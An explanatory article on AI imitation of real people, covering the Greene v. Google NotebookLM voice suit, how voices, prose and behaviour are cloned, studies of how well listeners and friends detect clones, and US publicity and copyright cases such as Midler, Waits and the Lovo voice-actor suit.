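# When AI Imitates a Person: Style, Voice, Behaviour and the Wrong of Copying Them

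## What is copied when an AI system imitates a person?

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition* on the US public radio network NPR for most of a decade. In the autumn of 2024, a former colleague emailed him to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. The colleague had heard NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns a user's documents into a chatty podcast with two synthetic hosts, and thought the male host sounded like Greene. The product never mentioned his name, but friends and relatives wrote to ask the same question, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026).

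Google denies any connection and says the voice belongs to a professional actor it hired. Greene has sued, and *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge let the suit go forward in October 2026. No court has yet decided whether the host sounds like Greene or, if it does, whether Google owes him anything.

Imitating a person here means producing new speech, writing, images, movement or decisions that other people recognise as characteristic of them. Impressionists, forgers and admiring young novelists have always done this. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, audio or video on request, lets almost anyone do it quickly and with little skill. In April 2023 the song "Heart on My Sleeve" drew more than fifteen million views on social media with vocals that passed for those of Drake and The Weeknd. The U.S. Copyright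 Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that neither artist knew of the song before it came out. In a more welcome use of the technology, the country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke, released his first song in over a decade.

### What there is to copy

The most direct thing to copy is a person's likeness, meaning their name, picture or other depiction. A voice is the sound of someone speaking or singing, including its pitch, timbre and accent. Style is the set of recurring choices, such as a novelist's clipped sentences or an illustrator's palette, that make work recognisable as one person's whatever its content. A mannerism is a habitual gesture, expression or way of speaking by which others can recognise someone. Habits of judgement and work are harder to identify, and include what an editor always cuts, which risks an investor refuses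 and the order in which a doctor asks questions. A behavioural clone is an AI system set up to answer, decide or work as one particular person would.

These categories overlap. Greene heard himself in the NotebookLM host's intonation, and also in the "uhhs" and "likes" that he had spent years trying to drop from his own speech. Those filler words could count as either voice or mannerism.

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a paper on AI "personality clones", divides the person more finely into the machinery that produces behaviour (voice, language, body), dispositions (values, traits, style), memory, and the way experience changes the person over time. Brunet conjectures that the machinery and the dispositions are easy to copy and are enough to satisfy a stranger in a short exchange. The way a person changes is hard to copy, because a copy stops sharing the original's life as soon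 as it is made. A clone built from ten years of an editor's notes would keep applying her taste from those years even after she changed her mind.

Brunet also distinguishes resembling a particular person from merely seeming human. A chatbot can pass for human without resembling anyone in particular. For example, NotebookLM's banter and filler words make its hosts sound human, but they don't by themselves copy anyone. An intermediate case is resembling a type of person, such as the warm, unhurried public-radio presenter. Adam Eisgrau, who directs AI copyright policy at the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks Greene may win if jurors find that the voice is fully his, but may not if they hear an "archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery" that Greene happens to share.

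Recognition also depends on the listener. Mike Pesca, a podcast host who used to work with Greene at NPR, told reporters that he had identified Greene immediately. Users online guessed several people, including the former tech podcaster Leo Laporte. Brunet treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different measuring instruments, so how close an imitation is depends on both the imitation and its audience. How close current systems come for each kind of listener has to be tested by experiment.

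### Identity, works and ideas in law

The US law that deals most directly with imitation is the right of publicity. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris and Roan, 2026), a guide to research prepared for Congress, gives its usual definition as a right to prevent unauthorised commercial uses of a person's name, image, likeness or voice. It is mainly state law, and states differ on whether it applies beyond advertising and whether people without a commercially valuable identity can invoke it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024). *Can someone own a voice?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, lists four elements of a claim. The plaintiff must be identifiable and must not have consented, the defendant must have gained commercially, and the use must have cost the plaintiff money.

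"Identity" here means roughly whatever lets others recognise a person, within limits that each state sets. The law first protected names and likenesses and has since widened to other "indicia" of identity, as Post and Rothman observe in the *Yale Law Journal*. California's statute covers name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. Indiana's also lists distinctive appearance, gesture and mannerisms, according to the *Indiana* page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity. Illinois's is the most open-ended of the three, protecting any attribute that identifies an individual to an ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener.

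Copyright protects original works fixed in a lasting form, such as books, paintings and recordings, and gives the owner exclusive rights to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display them. It does not protect people themselves. The copyright in a portrait photograph usually belongs to the photographer rather than the sitter. Copyright does not protect a broadcaster's voice, although it may protect each recording of it.

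Copyright protects a work's particular expression but not the ideas and methods behind it, a rule known as the idea-expression distinction. Anyone may write about a detective who solves murders without leaving an armchair, but may not copy another author's chapters about one. The Copyright Office treats style as unprotected, partly because it is hard to say where a style begins and ends apart from particular works.

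| What someone copies | Right of publicity | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Name, face, picture | Covers it in the states that recognise the right | Protects a photograph or painting, usually for whoever made it |
| Voice | Often covers it, though states differ on imitations as opposed to the person's actual voice | Protects a recording, not the voice |
| Mannerism | Covers it expressly in a few states, such as Indiana | Protects a film of the gesture, not the habit |
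| Style | No statute names it; some courts have protected a performer's style and others have refused | Protects particular works, not the style |
| Habits of judgement and work | Absent from California's and Indiana's lists; Illinois's wording might reach a habit that ordinary people could recognise | Excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" |

### Four ways to make an imitation

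The usual methods all start from a model that a developer has already trained, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly predicts a missing piece of some text, image or sound from an enormous collection, compares its prediction with the actual piece, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The finished model holds the adjusted parameters and does not look things up in the collection, though models can reproduce some passages that appeared there many times.

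The simplest method is to ask a general model for a story, picture or song "in the style of" a named person, without supplying any of that person's work. The name has an effect because it appeared in the training data alongside the person's works, reviews, captions and other people's pastiches, so it makes certain patterns more likely in the output. The person's own work contributes only if the developer included it in the training data, and even then it is a tiny part of the total. The method suits people with a lot of public material by or about them, and fails for those the training data barely covered. Some developers try to block it. The Copyright Office noted in 2024 that OpenAI had designed its image generator DALL·E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist. Such a block relies on the artist's name, so a user can still try describing the brushwork and colours instead.

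A user can also supply samples with the request, such as a dozen of a colleague's emails followed by an instruction to write another. The model continues the patterns in the samples, but its parameters do not change, so the imitation disappears once the user removes the samples. Retrieval automates this step for larger collections. The builder stores a person's reports, messages or interview transcripts in a searchable archive. When a question comes in, a search program inserts the most relevant passages into the request, so the person's own material is present every time the system answers. This is a common way to build a behavioural clone, because the archive can stand in for the person's memory as well as their manner.

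Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model. The builder continues training an existing model on a chosen set of examples, such as one author's books. For each word in the set, the model predicts what comes next, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the author's actual word more likely. The resulting model tends towards the author's habits even when the request contains no sample of the author's work, and often without the author's name. The author's work is essential for this training, but someone who later uses the model may never see a page of it.

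Voices can be copied more quickly through a method engineers call conditioning. A speech model trained on many speakers has parameters that reflect how the same sentence sounds in different voices. The user gives it a short recording of one person, sometimes only a few seconds long. In some designs the system converts the recording into a list of numbers that describe the speaker's pitch, timbre and accent; in others it treats the recording as the opening of a passage that it has to continue. It then speaks, in a matching voice, whatever text the user types. The model's parameters do not change. The resulting voice clone depends on the person's recording, even though the new audio need not contain any part of it.

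Any method that uses samples, training examples or a recording can take them from a stand-in instead of the person being imitated. A company that wants an author's manner can pay a skilled parodist to write the training examples, and one that wants a certain voice can record an actor who sounds similar. The output may then resemble someone whose books or recordings the company never used. Google says that the NotebookLM voice is based on a hired actor's, but it denies that the resemblance to Greene has anything to do with him.

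Whether the imitator used the person's own material matters a great deal to a copyright claim. The Copyright Office's view is that an artist might sue if an "in the style of" request reproduces protected parts of a particular work, and that training on an artist's own works to imitate them may also support a claim in some situations. If a stand-in supplied all the material, neither argument applies unless the output happens to copy a work. The source of the material matters much less to the right of publicity, which depends on whether people can identify the plaintiff. FIRE points out that this right covers imitating a likeness as well as literally copying it. Greene's complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), contains no copyright claim. It alleges that Google trained its voice model on his broadcasts, and that Google made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used".

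That second allegation is prudent, because an outsider can rarely tell from the output which method a developer chose. A close match is some evidence that the developer used the person's recordings, but a well-cast actor would also produce one.

### Harm and wrong

Greene alleges that he has lost licensing work because of the NotebookLM voice, and he also objects that Google should have asked him first. Either complaint could be justified without the other. The first is about a harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, such as a loss of income, reputation or peace of mind. The second is about a wrong, which is a breach of what one person owes another.

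A harm can occur with no wrong behind it. Meredith Rose, a legal analyst at the consumer group Public Knowledge, raised what she called a doppelganger problem in Scientific American's *Who Owns Your Voice in the Age of AI?*: any voice that an AI system generates at random is bound to sound like at least one real person. Suppose that the real person is a voice actor, and that clients who used to hire her now use the synthetic voice. She has lost income. Yet nobody chose her, used her recordings or traded on her reputation, and it is hard to name anyone who has failed in a duty to her. (That might change if the company learned of the likeness and began to advertise it.)

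An imitation can also wrong someone without harming them. Suppose a woman lends a friend her unpublished letters after he promises never to put them into an AI system. He does it anyway, out of curiosity, and has a model write a few new letters in her manner. Then he deletes everything and tells no one. She loses no money or reputation and suffers no distress, but he has still wronged her by breaking his promise. Some philosophers would say he also harmed her, by setting back her interest in controlling her letters. But on that view almost any breach of someone's rights counts as a harm, and the word no longer helps to distinguish imitations that leave a person worse off from those that merely disregard them.

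If Google's account is true, a man with a similar voice did a job, and Greene may be in something like the voice actor's position, because any licensing fees he lost as a result are still a loss. If Greene's account is true, Google took his voice without asking, whether or not a former colleague noticed.

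## How closely can AI systems imitate an individual?

When David Greene's friends thought they heard him in NotebookLM, they were comparing a synthetic voice with their memory of him. Researchers use a stricter test, in which they give judges a genuine sample and an imitation, or two imitations, and count how often the judges pick each one. Guessing between a genuine sample and an imitation gives the right answer about half the time, so if judges are right only 50% of the time, the imitation is as good as the original for those judges in that test.

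### Voices

In the usual listening test, people hear two clips and judge whether the same person is speaking in both. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used this test with 304 listeners and 220 American speakers, each cloned from two short recordings with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the typical listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the figure was 83%. It was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

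A second group of 300 heard one clip at a time and labelled it human or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 67% of the human voices and 61% of the clones. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better on longer ones.

Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger and more demanding version of the pairs test in *VIPBench*. Their 1,290 listeners compared interview and podcast clips of 100 American public figures with one another and with clones from a newer commercial system. Listeners answered "same" only 69% of the time for two genuine clips of one person from different recordings, 59% of the time for a genuine clip and a clone, and 26% of the time for clips of two different people of the same gender and a similar age and accent.

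In Tang and Groh's test, listeners matched a clone to the real speaker 59% of the time, and matched two genuine recordings of the same speaker only 69% of the time. One person can sound like two people in different rooms or moods, so a clone only has to resemble the speaker as closely as the speaker's own recordings resemble each other. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips through the same web application, which probably explains why listeners matched the genuine pairs so easily. Clones did worse than genuine recordings in both studies, by ten points in Tang and Groh's test and about seventeen in Barrington's.

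Tang and Groh also blended clones of two speakers in varying proportions. When the target speaker made up a tenth or less of the mix, 24% of answers were "same", rising to 37% at an even mix and 50% above nine-tenths. These averages show no obvious point at which a voice stops being one person's and becomes another's. A company that wanted a voice similar to someone's could choose how close to make it.

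A clone may also sound human without sounding much like its source. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether clones sound human. In October 2024, they mixed 40 human recordings with 40 clones, each built from about four minutes of speech, and asked 50 British listeners which were human. The listeners labelled 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones "human", a difference that could be due to chance. In a follow-up with 50 new listeners, the figures were 72% and 70%.

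The same experiments included voices that ElevenLabs had invented, and listeners took only about 40% of those for human. At that time, copying a real person's voice was a much better way to sound human than inventing one. Good clones also made people doubt genuine recordings. Listeners labelled the same 40 human clips "human" 81% of the time when they heard them among invented voices, but only 62% of the time among clones. However, Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and hesitations from every clip, including the human ones. Greene's friends may have relied on such cues, since his complaint is partly about the "uhhs".

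In a preregistered test (one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that participants could still tell real voices from synthetic ones at a rate significantly above chance (*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*).

#### Listeners who know the speaker

Most of these listeners did not know the people they were hearing. Even with Tang and Groh's public figures, listeners failed to name the speaker in 78% of trials. People who know the speaker judge clones differently. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of friends, then asked 47 of these people and 47 strangers to rate the recordings and clones for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. Strangers tended to rate the clones above the recordings. Friends rated the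 clones the same as the recordings or lower, and they liked a clone better the more closely they thought it resembled the speaker.

The study suggests that the strangers' preference arose because voice-cloning models tend to smooth accents and speaking styles towards a norm that listeners like. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) offers some support. Its listeners found clones of accented speakers easier to understand than the originals but less like them. Software that measures the distance between voices detected no such loss of likeness once the researchers allowed for each speaker's natural variation. So a clone could score well in a software check and still sound wrong to the speaker's family. A pilot study, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), is consistent with this. Its participants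 responded faster to the voices of people they knew than to strangers' voices, and gave them lower similarity scores.

If people attribute a speaker's personality to a chatbot that uses the speaker's voice, a company could make its chatbot seem trustworthy by giving it the voice of someone its users already trust. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, first with 17 students and the voice of their lecturer, and then with 65 followers of two online content creators. Participants rated the real person's personality from memory, then rated an animated character twice, once speaking in a clone of the familiar voice and once in a clone of a stranger's. If personality transfers with the voice, the character's ratings should be closer to the real person's when it uses the familiar voice.

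The familiar voice had only a slight and inconsistent effect. Among the students, it brought the ratings closer on likability and agreeableness, but not on competence or the other traits. Among the followers, neither effect reappeared and only extraversion moved, by less than a fifth of a point. That result would be easy to get by chance, because Kuch and colleagues tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. The character's stiff face also distracted people, and the study used open cloning tools rather than the best commercial ones. Even so, many followers recognised the voice, often remarking that it was a bit off, but they did not treat the character as the person it imitated.

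### Writing

The best evidence for prose comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which compared human and AI imitations of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing $75 a passage to imitate these authors in up to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received twenty excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

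In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from identical instructions. For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages and had a model describe the content of each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the original passages that the contestants were imitating out of the training data, so that the models could not have memorised them.

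Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without being told which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that better matched its style. The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who judged one another's work but never their own, and 516 college-educated general readers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage, with the odds ratio that Chakrabarty and colleagues report in brackets.

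| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| MFA writers | Better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers | Better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 8.16 does not mean that readers preferred the AI eight times out of nine. It works out at about three times out of four. (The percentages for prompted AI follow from the odds ratios by the same arithmetic.)

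Trained readers chose the human imitator about seven times in ten when the models were only prompted, but after fine-tuning they chose the machine about as often on style. Part of the reason is that fine-tuning removed the clichés and other habits that mark machine prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Copying does not explain the results, since the models' passages overlapped very little with the originals. Readers preferred the AI's version of the style for 29 of the 30 authors, so the result did not depend on a few who are easy to parody.

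Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only the raw text, and a person would still have to plan, steer and edit it into a book.

The study compared imitators with each other, so it leaves open whether readers would mistake the AI's passages for the author's own. The model had also trained on each author's complete works, while the human writers worked from twenty excerpts. A publisher choosing between a hired imitator and a fine-tuned model would face the same imbalance, so the result is still a useful comparison of two practical ways to get an imitation. It is weaker evidence of whether people or machines are better at picking up an author's style. Passages of 450 words also don't show whether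 a model can keep up that style over a whole novel.

Famous novelists are a favourable case for imitation because so much writing by and about them is public. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, instead studied 400 ordinary authors, including employees writing emails, reporters, bloggers and Reddit users. They gave each of six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another piece by that person, and asked for a new version in the person's style. Some programs then estimated whether the same author had written two texts, and another looked for signs of AI. On genuine pairs of human texts, the authorship checker was right roughly nine times out of ten.

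The models came fairly close on news articles and emails, where the format determines much of the style. On blogs and forum posts their tone became more generic, and the AI detector could still easily identify their output. Giving the models more samples helped only a little.

Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning because, in their view, most people have too little writing for it and keeping a separate model for each user is impractical. Their result is consistent with that of Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose expert readers also disliked prompted imitations, even though the imitated authors were famous. Together, the studies suggest that the method matters at least as much as the person's fame. It remains uncertain how much writing an ordinary person would need for fine-tuning to work. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that authors with more text were no easier to imitate than authors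 with less, but even their smallest collection was an established author's complete works.

### Conversation and judgement

A conversation is harder to fake than a passage of prose, because the other person can react to what the imitator writes. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) adapts this into the Personal Imitation Game. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with someone they know, the target, and with an impersonator posing as the target. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid questions that would immediately reveal who is who, such as what the interrogator gave the target for a birthday.

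Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with people only. Ten groups of three friends played three rounds each, taking turns in each role. Interrogators identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing with so few rounds. Yet their confidence averaged about 80%. In most groups, people relied on word choice, typing habits such as emoji and misspellings, and how diligent or outgoing each player seemed.

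The lead author then built a system to impersonate himself. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. He supplied an archive of 434,085 messages he sent or received on six platforms between 2013 and 2024, with names removed. For each reply, the system retrieved the 50 most relevant stretches of old conversation and gave them to the model, along with his scores on a personality test, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. It also paused before replying and typed at a human speed. Each reply cost about four cents.

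Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues, who had known him for six and a half years on average, played without knowing that any player was a machine. In one round the author was absent, and the AI competed with one of his friends to pass for him. Interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 games. In another round the AI played against the author, and interrogators chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

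As Wellyanto and colleagues point out, neither result differs reliably from chance. If the AI were a perfect copy, interrogators would choose the author about half the time. A score of 13 out of 20 is consistent with that, but also with friends who would correctly pick him four times in five over a longer series. The human rounds are another reason for caution. If friends can barely tell one friend from another in ten minutes of typing about an elephant, such a chat may reveal too little about anyone's identity for passing the test to mean much.

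The design also makes the results harder to interpret. The author was answering two chats at once when he competed with his clone, which may have made him seem less like himself. The AI always played the same role in the same round, so its scores against friends and against the author are not directly comparable. No version of the system ran without the personal archive, so there is no way to tell how much of its success came from the author's data rather than Gemini's general skill at conversation.

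The interviews after the games are more informative than the scores. Friends who spotted the AI often said that it exaggerated the author's style. It used too many emojis, opened three messages in the same way, and wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, when he usually saved it for the end. One friend called the AI incompetent and got no reaction, though the author would have pushed back. Another recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. Asked afterwards whether any player could have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

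Two other recent experiments, described by Wellyanto and colleagues, also used judges who knew the target. In IMPersona, a model passed as human with a person's acquaintances 44% of the time, but only when it was both fine-tuned on that person's message history and given a structured memory. In the Individual Turing Test, people ranked possible replies by how likely a volunteer was to have sent them. The methods tested failed to convince his acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments and in the Personal Imitation Game, so the scores probably understate how well AI could imitate people from the same archives today.

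An earlier experiment looked at a person's ideas instead of his habits of speech. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Judges then tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five, four of them written by the model, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, and about 300 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The judges assessed whether an answer sounded like Dennett, not whether he would have agreed with it.

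Researchers can test whether a model predicts what someone thinks by comparing its answers with the person's. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans, gave each transcript to a language model, and had it answer a standard social survey as that person would. The models matched their person's answers about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The 85% that Park's team reported is the first figure divided by the second, not the share of answers the models got right.

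People's own consistency is a sensible ceiling for imitation, because nobody is perfectly predictable. Brunet goes further, arguing that a long-running copy should match the range of responses a person might give rather than reproduce any particular one.

Later work on behavioural clones of this kind, which researchers call "digital twins", has been less encouraging. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2026), whose results Wellyanto and colleagues summarise, built each twin from more than 500 answers a participant had given about themselves, and tested the twins in 19 preregistered studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' responses and those of the people they imitated was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual.

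These findings are compatible with Park's. On many survey questions most people give similar answers, so a model that predicts the typical answer will often be right about any one person. Predicting where one person departs from the others is much harder, but it matters most for a behavioural clone. An employer who copies a particular investor or editor is presumably paying for the decisions that other investors and editors would not make.

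### What counts as a close imitation

People who don't know the person being imitated can judge an imitation only by what they expect of people in general, or of a type of person. They may even prefer a voice clone that has lost part of the speaker's accent. Their judgements are still the ones that matter for an advertisement, or when a fraudster phones a bank that has never spoken to the customer.

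A friend has years of examples to compare an imitation with, and notices when it leaves out an argument the person would make as well as when it uses a word they wouldn't. But the friends in these experiments knew that someone was trying to trick them. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that in everyday life people assume their correspondents are who they claim to be, so a clone that fails in the experiments might well succeed in ordinary correspondence.

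Imitating a person's style and predicting their decisions are separate abilities. A program could forecast an investor's choices in a spreadsheet without producing a sentence that sounds like her, and a chatbot could copy her manner exactly but recommend shares she would never buy. The Individual Turing Test found some evidence that different methods suit the two tasks. Fine-tuning better captured a volunteer's everyday chat style, while systems that searched his old messages did better on his opinions and preferences.

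People can also recognise whom an imitation resembles without being fooled by it. In Kuch and colleagues' study, some followers recognised the creator's voice in the clone but said it was slightly wrong. A test that counts only mistaken identities would miss this recognition and score the clone as a failure.

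## What claim does a person have against a sound-alike voice?

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam was making television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars, each set to a hit song from the 1970s. It wanted the original singers, but Bette Midler's manager declined when told the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backing vocals for Midler for ten years, and told her to "sound as much as possible like" Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance". Ford had a licence to use the song, and the commercial neither named nor showed Midler. After it aired, people told Midler that it sounded exactly like her.

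Midler sued. The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but ruled against her, knowing of no law against imitating a voice. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* It held that under California law, a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product commits a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). The judges added that they were not outlawing every imitation of a voice in advertising.

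The judges in Midler v. Ford Motor Co. reasoned that a voice identifies a person much as a face does, since people recognise a friend from a few words on the telephone. They also asked why the advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, had approached Midler if her voice was worth nothing to it. In 1989 a jury awarded her $400,000 against the agency, after the trial judge released Ford from the case.

The singer Tom Waits, who publicly refused to do commercials, won a larger sum. In 1988 an advertising agency working for Frito-Lay wrote a Doritos jingle modelled on his song "Step Right Up", itself a parody of advertising patter. It hired Stephen Carter, a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years and could imitate his gravelly voice. The agency went ahead although its lawyer had warned of the legal risk. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation, $2 million in punitive damages and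 $100,000 for false endorsement. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the Ninth Circuit struck out the $100,000 because it duplicated other damages, and upheld the rest.

Of the $375,000, only $100,000 was the market price of Waits's services. The rest was $75,000 for damage to his goodwill and professional standing and $200,000 for injury to his feelings. The jury therefore compensated him for the affront as well as the lost fee.

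The trial judge in Waits's case also told the jury that a voice is widely known if a large number of people know it across a relatively large area. The imitation had to be good enough for people familiar with Waits's voice to believe that he was singing, and reminding them of him was not enough. That is a demanding standard for anyone who complains that a synthetic voice sounds rather like theirs.

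### Why copyright does not help

Copyright law treats a recorded song as two works, the composition and the recording. Ford had licensed the composition, and its agency took nothing from Midler's recording, because Hedwig made a new recording of the song. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act allows this. The owner of a recording can stop others from duplicating or remixing its actual sounds, but cannot stop a new recording made entirely of other sounds, even if those sounds "imitate or simulate" the original. The committee report on the Act says this holds even when one performer sets out to copy another "as exactly as possible". The rule protects cover bands and tribute acts, and it also applies to a voice clone reading a new script.

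Against David Greene, Google made a version of the argument that California cannot punish people for imitating recordings if Congress chose to let them. It moved his case from state to federal court on the ground that he was really complaining about copied recordings, which only federal copyright law governs. In July 2026, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument in *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) and sent the case back to state court. He wrote that Greene's claims concern the output of Google's system, which Greene says resembles his voice, and that any copying was only a means of producing it. Google also argued that, unlike in *Midler*, no human mimic was involved. Breyer answered that *Midler* was about imitating a voice, whoever or whatever does it.

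The ruling settles only which court hears the case. In it, Breyer distinguished Greene's claim from that of the singer Debra Laws, who objected when Sony used a sample of one of her recordings in another artist's song. Laws lost because her whole complaint was about the use of a copyrighted recording. So, oddly, a company that replays a singer's recording under licence may be safer from a claim by her than a company that hires someone to sing like her.

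### The actors who supplied their own recordings

Hedwig and Carter were human imitators. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice-over actors in New York, allege that the company Lovo cloned their voices from recordings they had sold it. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (July 2025) decided which of their claims could go forward. At that stage he had to assume their allegations were true.

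Lovo sells software that reads text aloud in synthetic voices. According to the actors, its staff approached them under pseudonyms on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. In 2020, an account called User25199087 told Lehrman that it wanted recordings for internal academic research. He asked for a guarantee that it would use them for nothing else, received one, and sold the recordings for $1,200. Sage had sold hers for $400 in 2019, after a user she now believes was one of Lovo's founders assured her that they were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company.

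In the summer of 2023 the two actors heard a podcast episode about the Hollywood strikes whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. The narrator was a Lovo voice called "Kyle Snow", which they say was the software's default. They then found Sage's voice on sale as "Sally Coleman". They also found that Lovo had played her real recording next to the clone in a pitch to investors, to show how good the copy was. When their lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that the two "fictitious characters" had sold poorly, and that it had removed them. Lovo did not deny making them from the actors' recordings.

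| Claim | Oetken's ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages set out the recordings, the price and the limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | The statute's word "voice" covers a recognisable clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it did not have |
| Copyright: use of Sage's real recording in marketing | Survived | Lovo copied the recording itself |
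| Copyright: use of recordings to train the software | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The actors had not explained what training involves |
| Copyright: the clones' new speech | Dismissed | Section 114(b) allows imitation |
| Federal trademark law: false association and false advertising | Dismissed | Clients buy the actors' voices mainly as a service, and Lovo openly sold its voices as clones |
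| Fraud | Dismissed | Lovo's false promises were already the subject of the contract claim |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law replaces such claims in New York |

The contract claim came closest to what the actors had been told. Lovo argued that there was no valid written agreement, partly because its employees had not used their names. Oetken replied that a username can serve as a signature. Lovo also relied on Fiverr's general terms, which give buyers the copyright in work they pay for. But under the same terms, buyers may not use voice-overs in commercials unless they pay extra, and Lovo conceded that it had not paid extra. A contract binds only the people who made it, however, and Lehrman had no agreement with the podcast's producers or with Lovo's other subscribers.

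New York's Civil Rights Law lets a living person sue anyone who uses their voice in the state for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that because New York added a rule about digital replicas of the dead in 2021, the legislature must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Judge Oetken disagreed, because the state's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image can be a person's "portrait", and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. Giving the voices invented names didn't help Lovo either, because, he observed, anyone could avoid the statute if a new name were a defence.

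Lovo has since filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken paused the case in May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on a further motion to dismiss. No court has decided whether Lovo broke its promises or the law. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, so the actors might collect little even if they won.

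### Resemblances that companies deny

Lovo admitted whose recordings it had used. In the better-known disputes, the company says that the voice belongs to someone else.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson in September 2023 to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. In May 2024 the company demonstrated a more conversational version of the chatbot with a voice called Sky. Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI companion. Johansson said that Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her, and OpenAI withdrew it.

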